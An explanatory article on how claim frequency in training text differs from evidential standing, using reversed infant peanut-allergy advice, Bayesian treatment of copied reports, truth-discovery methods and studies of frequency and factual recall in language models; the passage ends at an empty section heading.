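# Evidential standing and claim frequency: what language models learn from repeated, corrected and retracted claims

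## What is the difference between a common claim and a well-supported one?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they can recall from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Those collections hold many claims that people once accepted and later corrected or withdrew. The old version of a claim can far outnumber the new one, because it may have spread for years before anybody corrected it, and web pages often stay up after they go out of date. For many claims, the most common version is also the one that the evidence supports. For example, nearly every page that names the capital of France correctly names Paris. When the two versions differ, a model might give either one.

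### Peanuts and infants

Official advice on when a baby should first eat peanuts has roughly reversed since 2000. *Peanut Allergy* (1998), a report by the British government's Committee on Toxicity, advised families with a history of eczema, asthma, hay fever or other allergic disease to keep peanuts from their children until at least age three. The committee called its advice precautionary. It had found the data on mothers' diets inconclusive, but peanut reactions can kill, and it thought it unwise to discount a link. Two years later the American Academy of Pediatrics also recommended waiting until age three. In 2008 the academy reported a lack of convincing evidence for the delay but offered no further guidance, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*.

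By then there was some reason to suspect that delay did harm. Researchers had found that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually start eating peanut foods at about seven months. Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the idea directly in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, known as the LEAP trial. They enrolled 640 infants between four and eleven months old who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision so the researchers could see who reacted.

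Among the 530 children who had shown no reaction to peanut on a skin test at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut had the allergy at five, against 1.9% of those who ate it. Among the 98 who had shown a slight reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. For the two groups combined, they were 17.2% and 3.2%, which *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* puts as about one case prevented for every seven infants fed peanut. The trial had no placebo, so families knew which group they were in, and Du Toit and colleagues left out low-risk infants and the 76 whose skin reactions were largest. But the effect was big, and it went in the opposite direction from the old advice. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that a follow-up study found the protection lasted through a year without peanuts.

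*Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) then reversed the earlier advice. It recommended introducing peanut as early as four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, with allergy testing strongly considered first. For infants with milder eczema it recommended around six months, and for all other infants, whatever age suited the family's habits.

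None of this removed the old advice from the web. The committee's 1998 report was still on its website in September 2025, and the summary that sets out the advice has no notice of withdrawal. The Independent's *Warning to mothers over nut allergy*, a news story about that report, is also still online. It gives the advice in the present tense and dates the news only as "yesterday". *Irish Infant Allergy and Nutrition* reviewed more than 20 documents and webpages from Irish and European health organisations and found that some conflicted with current recommendations on allergens. Corrections repeat the old advice too. In Harvard Health's *The latest on a simple way to help prevent food allergies in kids*, a paediatrician mentions the old rule about waiting until two or three while telling parents to feed babies peanut products, so a program that only counted mentions would count that page once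 for each side.

### Frequency and standing

*Claim frequency* is how many times a claim appears in a body of text, including copies. *Evidential standing* is how well all the available evidence, including later corrections, supports the claim. A thousand more copies of the 1998 leaflet would raise the frequency of its advice without changing its evidential standing, though a thousand independent studies could change that standing.

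A claim's frequency is easy to define and, given the text, to count. Assessing its evidential standing takes judgement, but there are procedures for it, such as GRADE, which Togias and colleagues used. GRADE rates a body of evidence as high, moderate or low according to how likely further research is to change the recommendation. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" but can be rated lower, for instance because the data are sparse or the patients unrepresentative. A low rating means that readers should expect advice based on the evidence to change, not that a study is wrong. The 1998 advice was official, but readers had reason to expect it to change too.

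A claim can lose standing in more than one way. The difference matters for a language model because each way leaves a different trace in text.

*Retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper for error, misconduct or another stated reason. It applies to one document and is recorded in a notice, which copies of the paper may not include. The paper's claim can still be well supported if other papers provide evidence for it.

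*Supersession* happens when better evidence or an official revision replaces an accepted claim, even if nobody withdraws it. The academy's report *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008) states that it replaces an earlier policy statement, but someone reading an unamended copy of that earlier statement would not learn that it had been replaced.

When consensus changes gradually, there may be no single document that records the change. *Real-World LEAP Implementation* divides the guidelines on feeding peanuts to infants since the 1990s into three periods: one of avoidance, one from about 2008 when the avoidance advice had been removed, and one from about 2016 of early introduction. In Australia, removing the old advice changed little by itself, and most parents still kept peanuts from infants for the whole first year. A page written in 2010 could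 have accurately reported that experts no longer had a recommendation.

The peanut case mixes supersession with gradual change, which is still under way. Britain's NHS now gives around six months as the age to introduce peanut, on its *food allergies* page. In June 2026 officials were preparing to review that advice because of evidence for starting at around four months, according to NARF's *Can introducing peanut earlier help prevent food allergy?* (2026), an allergy charity's summary of a newspaper report. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics reported in 2025 that peanut allergy among children under four had fallen by 27.2% after the new guidance. Critics point out that the study didn't record what the infants ate, and that a fall in eczema might explain the decline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Peanut allergies plunged after reversal of guidance on infant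 exposure, study finds*. The randomised trial is the main evidence here, however the later figures are interpreted.

### What next-word prediction rewards

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's *weights*, its internal numbers, to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of training text.

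The score that training tries to lower is the *cross-entropy loss*. At each position the loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability near 1, the loss is near 0; if it gave the word almost no chance, the loss is very large. Now take some context c, and let p(x | c) be the share of cases in which the word x follows c in the text. The average loss in that context is

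−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c),

with the sum running over all possible next words. This sum splits into two parts. One is the entropy of p, which depends only on the text and which no model can reduce. The other measures the mismatch between q and p; it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Whether the text is true doesn't enter into the formula.

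Suppose that a collection contains 100 pages with the sentence "Babies at risk of allergy should first eat peanuts", that 90 go on with "after the age of three" and 10 with "in the first year", and that nothing earlier on the pages tells them apart. (The numbers are invented.) Treat each ending as a single unit, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the old advice. The average loss, with natural logarithms, is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), and it is lowest at q = 0.9:

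| Probability given to the old advice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 2.08 |

If 90% of the text gives the old advice and 10% gives the advice that the evidence supports, a model that put 90% of its probability on the supported advice would have a loss more than six times the minimum, and training would push it back toward the split in the text. What a user sees also depends on how the system picks words. If it draws them at random according to the trained model's probabilities, it gives the old advice nine times in ten. If it always takes the most probable continuation, which is a common setting, it gives the old advice every time.

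That example assumed that nothing else on the pages distinguished the old advice from the new. Real pages have dates, publishers and styles, and what matters is how often each piece of advice appears in a given context. Suppose 88 of the 90 old-advice pages date from before 2015, while the other two and all ten new-advice pages are later. Among the later pages, the new advice leads by ten to two. A model that had learned to use the date would give the new advice about 83% of the time after a late date and the old advice after an early one, and it would have a lower loss than a model that ignored dates. Using the source would also lower the loss if health agencies and parenting forums tend to give different advice. The old advice is also sometimes the right continuation, for example after "In 2000, American paediatricians told parents to". Next-word prediction therefore rewards a model to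 some extent for learning who says what, and when.

How far this goes in practice is an empirical question. The Independent's "yesterday" helps a model only if the text it trains on includes the date. A user who asks when a baby can have peanuts usually gives no date or source either, so the answer depends on which pages the question most resembles. The mathematics also describes an ideal case. Most long contexts occur only once in any collection, so a model can't rely on their frequencies and has to generalise from similar contexts, and the formula doesn't specify how it will do that.

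### Predicting and asserting

A model that gives the old advice a probability of 0.9 is predicting the text of the pages correctly. Problems arise when someone asks it a question and treats the most probable continuation as a statement about infants. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two standards for such statements. An AI system is *truthful* if what it says is true, and *honest* if what it says matches what it believes. Truthfulness is easier to check because it doesn't require deciding what it would mean for a machine to believe something. The paper lists training a model to imitate human text on the web among the techniques that may lead to untruthful AI.

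However, a chatbot's answers depend on more than pretraining. A model's *parametric memory* is what it can recall from its weights, without documents or search, and pretraining supplies most of it. A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer from this memory alone.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, for example by training the model on good answers, and they can also use it to add or correct facts. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can change what the model recalls.

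*Retrieval* does not change the model's weights. The system searches a collection or the web and adds the documents it finds to the prompt before the model answers. The search can return a guideline newer than anything in the training data, but it can just as easily return the 1998 news story.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early and influential statement of the problem. It contains 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to superstition, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions are designed to elicit *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that the training objective favours because they are likely given the model's training text. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human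 participant.

Larger models generally did worse, and this finding drew the most attention. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. This would be expected if larger models match their training text more closely. But Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining questions might have had some odd form that large models handled badly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. This is decent evidence that the misconceptions caused the false answers, but it is indirect because Lin and colleagues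 did not count how often each false answer appeared in the training data.

The pattern did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) noted that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 2021 result doesn't hold as a general law about scale. The newer scores should also be read with some care. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false answers differed in form. Evans, Chua and Lin released a two-choice version in response, but according to *judging by the cover*, a project page on the flaw, a plain statistical model can still tell its true answers from false ones by surface features such as length and hedging. This flaw doesn't affect the 58%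 from 2021, which came from answers that models wrote out in full.

Even a clean high score on TruthfulQA would leave the main question open. Few of its claims resemble the peanut advice. The belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, for example, never had any evidential standing to lose, and many pages debunk it. A model could do well on such questions by weighing evidence, by learning from fine-tuning which answers people approve of, or by repeating a very common debunking.

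## How much should repetition count as evidence?

Repetition is often good evidence. If ten doctors examine a patient separately and all find a broken wrist, the wrist is probably broken. But if nine of them only read the notes of the one who examined the patient, those nine add very little. We need to know how much weight repetition deserves in cases like these to judge whether a language model gives it too much, and probability theory gives a fairly exact answer.

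### Ten reports or ten copies

*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The rule is

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

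The fraction at the end is the report's *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a report supporting a claim would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so it triples the odds that the claim is true.

A second report multiplies the odds again, but its probabilities now have to take the first report into account:

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false).

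If the two reporters worked independently, the first report changes neither probability, and the ratio is 3 again. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 3^10, which is 59,049. But if the second report is an exact copy of the first, it was going to appear whether or not the claim was true. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is also 1, and ten exact copies of one report multiply the odds by 3 in total.

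Now add one strong study on the other side, with a likelihood ratio of 50 against the claim. Starting from even odds, and with invented numbers throughout, the results are:

| Reports for the claim | Odds before the contrary study | Odds after it | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reports | 59,049 to 1 for | about 1,181 to 1 for | 99.9% |
| One report in ten exact copies | 3 to 1 for | about 17 to 1 against | 6% |
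| One report and nine partial copiers | 6.8 to 1 for | about 7 to 1 against | 12% |

The partial copiers in the last row repeat the original 80% of the time and otherwise investigate for themselves. Each has a ratio of (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 1.1. Outweighing the contrary study would take four independent reports, or the original report plus 31 partial copiers. Someone who knows only that ten pages make the same claim can't tell which row of the table applies. The training loss described in the previous section doesn't distinguish the rows either, since it depends on how often the words occur.

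### Do followers add anything?

Philosophers arrived at the same formula by asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued against counting the other experts on each side, because a guru with enough slavish followers would win such a count. He also pointed out that a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person passes it on. A follower's agreement adds support only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so their agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if that figure is the same for true and false beliefs.

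Goldman accepted that the number of experts who agree can matter. A second expert's agreement can add evidence if they ran a separate experiment, or if they listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. Scientists often have reason to criticise one another, so a layperson can presume some independence among them. When opinion is divided, though, a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

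In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. His main counterexample involves people who choose carefully whom to follow. Alves and Posselt explain it in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with people who repeat a weather forecast. These people may know little about weather but a lot about which forecasters have been right before, so their agreement is evidence about the forecaster and, indirectly, about the weather.

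This seems right, but the effect has a limit, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and that rain and dry weather are equally likely. If she predicts rain, the odds of rain are 7 to 3. If someone who trusts 80% of good forecasters and 20% of useless ones then repeats her prediction, the odds rise to about 4.6 to 1, because the repetition makes it more likely that she is good. However many such followers repeat it, the odds can't exceed 9 to 1, which is what they would be if she were known to be good. Coady's follower also appears to meet Goldman's condition, at least if the probabilities are those of a listener who is unsure whether the forecaster is good, because the follower is then more likely to agree with her prediction of rain if it is going to rain than if it isn't.

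Jennifer Lackey (2013) raised a related objection. She distinguished blind reliance from *autonomous* reliance, in which a person assesses the source, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already know. She argued that a person who relies on a source autonomously can add support, even if their belief rests entirely on the source's word. Someone who merely parrots an expert adds none, but in her view that is because parroting is irrational, so the parrot was never the expert's equal.

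In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett accepts much of what Lackey says about particular cases but not her conclusion. He imagines a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement is some evidence that her answer is right. If Beth is right five times in six, it would raise the odds on her answer from 5:1 to 10:1. If Chad only judged Beth to be reliable and then copied her, the evidence is his judgement of Beth. Someone who already knew of that judgement would learn nothing more from seeing his answer, and would have the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam. Barnett's test for whether agreement adds evidence is whether one could have predicted it.

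That test also detects dependence between sources that haven't copied each other. Barnett describes one person who sexes chickens by their head movements and millions who do it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions are in effect a single witness. Something similar applies to ten health agencies that interpret the same trial by the same rules. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both are valuable in a group of experts.

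So followers who check the claim itself can add much more evidence than followers who check only its source. Nine followers who each caught half of all mistakes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 2^9, or 512, if they missed mistakes independently of one another. If they all missed the same mistakes, they would multiply the odds by only 2.

Coady goes further with rumours, arguing that we usually have more reason to believe one as it spreads, because people tend not to repeat what they find implausible. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, replies that people also find a false story plausible when it fits their other false beliefs. Medieval Europeans who were hostile to Jews believed and spread the blood libel, and its spread was no evidence for it. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate and to become more so over time, probably because the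 people who pass them on care whether they are true and often know somebody who can check.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Anyone applying this reasoning to the web has to work out who copied whom and who is reliable, usually from the claims alone. Database researchers call this problem *truth discovery*. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates its method with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The entries are abbreviated names of universities and companies, and the true ones are in bold.

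| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | **MIT** | **MSR** | **MSR** | **UCI** | **Google** |
| Source B | Berkeley | **MSR** | **MSR** | AT&T | **Google** |
| Source C | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| Source D | **MIT** | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |
| Source E | MS | UWisc | **MSR** | BEA | UW |

D and E copied from C, and E added errors of its own. A simple majority vote therefore gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

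The method detects copying mainly through shared mistakes. The question of who employs Halevy has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under the paper's formula, each true answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

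In the first round the program hasn't yet estimated which answers are true, so it treats any pair that often agrees as likely to involve copying. It puts the probability of copying at 0.99 for each pair among C, D and E, and at 0.87 for A and B. It then gives less weight to votes that may be copied. For Halevy, C's vote for UW counts as 1. D's counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, about 0.21, which is the chance that D found the answer independently. E may have copied from C or D, so its vote counts as 0.21 squared, about 0.04. The three votes total about 1.25. A and B's two votes for Google total 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87), about 1.30, so Google narrowly wins.

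After this round the program has four of the five employers right, and it uses these answers to re-estimate who copied whom. A and B now share only true answers, so the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18, and Google's vote rises to 1.85. The program still rates copying among C, D and E as likely. Carey's employer is still wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes while UCI and AT&T have one each.

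To fix this, Dong and colleagues also estimated each source's accuracy. If a source is right with probability A and there are n possible wrong answers, its vote has a weight of nA/(1 − A), which is a likelihood ratio like those above. With five possible wrong answers, a source that is right 97% of the time has a weight of 162, and one that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 3.3. The program estimates accuracy from its current answers, uses those estimates to revise the answers, and repeats. In the fourth round it picks UCI. By the eleventh it estimates the accuracy of the five sources at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true figures of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

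The program has to allow for copying from the start. Otherwise the most-copied source wins the early votes, looks accurate as a result, and gains even more weight. TruthFinder, an earlier method that did not detect copying between particular sources, rated all of source C's claims as true.

The approach also worked on real data. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, applied it to 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops and checked the author lists it produced against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. Voting got 71% of the lists right. Allowing only for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing only for copying raised it to 83%. Allowing for both, and giving credit for similar spellings, raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops got 58% right, so popularity was a poor guide to accuracy here.

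The bookshop method works less well for superseded claims because it assumes that the truth doesn't change and that independent sources make different mistakes. Two pages that advise waiting until age three to give peanuts may each have correctly reported the advice of their day. *Integrating Conflicting Data* acknowledges that out-of-date values are more common than other errors and adjusts the formula for them, which makes a shared error weaker evidence of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from a good source is also hard to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) offers a partial remedy by looking for sources whose accuracy on the entries they share with another source differs sharply from their accuracy on the rest.

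Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried estimating reliability on a much larger scale. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, they scored 119 million webpages by the correctness of the facts on them rather than by the links between pages. The scores were based on 2.8 billion facts that a program had extracted. Because the program sometimes extracted facts incorrectly, they designed their model to distinguish its errors from errors on the page. Manual checks of a subset supported the scores. However, each score is an average, so a page that is right about almost everything can score well even if its information about peanuts is out of date.

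### When official standing misleads

A reader who can't check a claim can often sensibly trust official sources instead of counting repetitions. Coady defines official information as information endorsed by an institution with the power to influence belief. Alexandra objects that the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* was official even if its readers didn't believe it. On both accounts, official information can still be false. The British government's 1998 peanut advice was official, but the later trial contradicted it.

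Journals retract papers for plagiarism as well as for false results, and the reason affects how far the odds should move. If a paper merely copied another's findings, it never added much evidence, so its retraction should change little. If its data were false, its likelihood ratio becomes 1, as if nobody had published it. If the contrary study in the first example turned out to have false data, retracting it would remove the evidence against the claim with one report in ten copies, but wouldn't strengthen that report. The odds would return from 17 to 1 against the claim to 3 to 1 in favour.

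Official endorsements may also depend on one another. Goldman notes that established authorities certify newcomers partly for accepting what the authorities regard as basic, so a credential partly reflects agreement with those who grant it. American courts have come to rely less on agreement among experts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its methods were generally accepted in their field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient.

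Sometimes a lone dissenter is right even though the majority is competent and independent. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, traces the usual faith in majorities to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of sufficiently competent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. The theorem assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever answer they give. Suppose that doctors reading scans notice a certain small tumour half the time when it is there, and wrongly report one 5% of the time when it isn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a tumour, while a "no" has a ratio of only 1.9 against. If the odds of a tumour were even before the readings, one "yes" and two "no"s raise them to about 2.8 to 1. A habitual contrarian's dissent has a ratio of 1, because they would have objected whatever the scan looked like.

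### What a sound weighting requires

A page should count as evidence according to how much more likely it was to appear if its claim is true than if it is false, given the pages already counted. Estimating this takes some knowledge of where the page got the claim, whether anyone checked it first, how reliable the source is on that subject, and when the page was written. An official endorsement is one more report, and its weight depends on the institution's record and the evidence it had.

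Repeating a correction doesn't add evidence for it either. A thousand news stories about the peanut trial still describe one trial. That trial outweighs the old leaflets because it was randomised, and it would still outweigh them if only one newspaper had covered it.

A claim's frequency still deserves some weight when a reader knows nothing else about its sources, since a few of the people behind a thousand pages have probably checked it. Exact weighting is impractical on the web, because comparing every pair among 119 million pages would take about 7 quadrillion comparisons. A language model can't reasonably be expected to do that, but one that weighs evidence should at least become more confident in a claim after ten independent reports than after ten copies of one report, when the text makes clear which they are.

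## Do pretrained models favour the version they have read most often?

An ideal next-word predictor would give each version of a claim about as often as its training text does. Most developers keep their training data private, which makes it hard to check how close real models come to this. Researchers have worked mainly with open models, whose training text anyone can search. Most have started by testing whether a model is more likely to get a fact right when its training text mentions that fact more often, which is a simpler question than which version of a claim the model is most likely to give.

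### Frequency and recall

Pretrained models do favour the version they have read most often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several large training collections for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

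The document counts were rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, but people who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model, deleted every document they had counted for a sample of questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many documents before the deletion. It changed little on questions that had few, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the model knew the answers because of the documents. But deleting all of them doesn't show how much a tenth or hundredth document adds.

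Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, repeated the comparison with cleaner counts. They had a language model check that each document answered the question, and they tested nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on a single public collection of 97 million web documents. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were found in more than 50 documents as on questions whose answers were found in one to five. The smallest models didn't show a gap this large, but they got fewer than 2% of the questions right.

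*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how the link between frequency and recall develops during training. It used *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at intervals) of an open model, OLMo-7B, and tested them on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 10,000 training steps, a fact's frequency was only weakly related to the chance that the model recalled it. By 30,000 steps, the correlation between that chance and the logarithm of frequency was 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight line), and at 400,000 steps it was 0.93.

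Frequency was a weaker guide to individual facts. For English, the best simple rule was to predict that the model would recall any fact found in at least 108 documents. This rule was right for 82% of the facts, but predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been right for about 80%. In other languages, the model also recalled some facts that rarely appeared in that language in its training text, mostly because the English versions were common.

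Frequency seems to affect how a model stores a fact as well as whether it can recall it. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, one formula, *Ws* + *b*, with fixed *W* and *b*, converts the list for any country, *s*, into approximately the list for its capital. Researchers can use such a formula to change a model's answer, for example to make it name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that these changes worked in OLMo-7B more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the training data, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for another open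 model, GPT-J, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

### Frequent facts that models forget

A model can read about something a thousand times and still forget it, which these averages do not show. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled what each name, pronoun or description refers to, so that "the team" can count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. They tested one model every 20,000 steps and counted which facts it had learned or forgotten since the previous test. It learned frequent facts more often, but it also forgot them more often. They put forgetting at 5.2% for facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and learning at 8% for facts that appeared in ten or fewer. The model forgot frequent facts more often partly because it had learned more of them, and a model can only forget what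 it has learned.

Wording may be one reason. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president". The effect of a mention may therefore depend on how it is worded. Frequent facts were also harder to override. When Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement before the question, such as that the capital of France is Rome, the model was more likely to keep its original answer if that answer had often appeared with the subject in training.

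Frequency explains less when a question has no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models asked to name any member of a category, such as a tree or a tool. The models largely agreed (95% of the answers for trees were "oak"), but their favourite answer was the one most common in text in only 14 of 96 categories. Favourites made up 63% of answers on average, whereas they would have made up 12% if the models had picked words in proportion to their frequency in text. This doesn't contradict the recall studies, because the frequency of the word "oak" isn't the frequency of any claim about oaks. It does suggest that word counts alone aren't enough to predict a model's answers.

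### Facts with two documented answers

Each fact in the recall studies had one accepted answer. Studying what happens to a rarer version requires facts on which sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected such facts for their benchmark, ElephantBench. One of its questions is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some websites give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

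Pan and colleagues started with web documents that a standard quality filter would have removed, because these contain more obscure facts. A language model labelled each document by topic. A program then paired documents that shared a topic or mentioned the same person, place or event, and the language model classified each pair as agreeing about some fact, disagreeing, or dealing with different facts. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote two questions for each of 4,127 disagreements, 8,254 in total. One question names the subject and the other only describes it.

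Most of these questions failed the checks that followed. A language model had to confirm that the original documents supported both answers, and a web-searching agent had to find independent, authoritative support for each. Human reviewers then read the evidence. The 1,094 questions that remained come from only 402 separate disagreements.

The 32 models that Pan and colleagues tested had no documents or search. The instructions told them to give every value they remembered if they recalled that reputable sources disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of those that both marked. Some of the results are:

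| Model | Both answers | Only one answer | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models almost always gave at least one of the two answers, but even Kimi K3, the top scorer, gave both only about half the time. Larger models did better. For 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers. Models did especially badly when the disagreement came from a change over time or from the unclear boundaries of an event, the group of questions closest to superseded claims. On these questions, they gave both answers 18.3% of the time on average and only one answer 56.9% of the time.

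Pan and colleagues then looked at whether the number of documents behind each answer predicted these scores. They counted documents in the web collection from which they had drawn the questions, leaving out the ones they had used to write each question. They took the logarithm of each count, because a few answers had far more documents than the rest, and fitted the equation

share of models with a given result = α + β₁ × (documents for the commoner answer) + β₂ × (documents for the rarer answer) + error.

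They fitted it separately for each column of the table above. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ show how far the share changes when one count rises by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) and the other stays the same. In percentage points, they are:

| One standard deviation more documents for | Both answers | Only one answer | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commoner answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
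| The rarer answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When the more common answer had more documents, more models recalled at least one answer instead of none, and when the rarer answer had more documents, more models recalled both instead of just one. As in the recall studies, a model seems to need enough documents for each version before it can recall that version. There is less evidence here that the common version stops models from recalling the rarer one, since extra documents for the common version went with only a 4-point drop in complete answers.

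These are correlations, and the counts come from a stand-in for the models' real training data. An answer supported by many documents may also differ in other ways, for example by being on Wikipedia, which developers often include several times in training data. The scores also don't show which answer a model gave when it gave only one. Pan and colleagues infer that it was usually the more common one, which seems likely. When they asked for the price of a cheap Indian smartphone, for instance, nearly all the partial answers gave the widely reported figure of about $4 and left out a report of $7.

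A bigger difficulty for the question of evidential standing is that ElephantBench counts both answers as correct and gives only partial credit for one. For Mother Teresa's birthday, the models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, so a model that gave only the 26th was right but got partial credit. For the first vote on New Zealand's same-sex marriage bill, an early report had 78 votes in favour and a later one had 80. Pan and colleagues describe this as a corrected tally, yet a model that gave only the corrected figure would also get partial credit. Qwen3.5-2B gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's year of birth when it answered at once. When it reasoned first, it settled on 1818 as the accepted year, and its score fell. ElephantBench therefore measures whether a model remembers the rarer account, which it must do before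 it can weigh the two, but not whether it prefers the better-supported one.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

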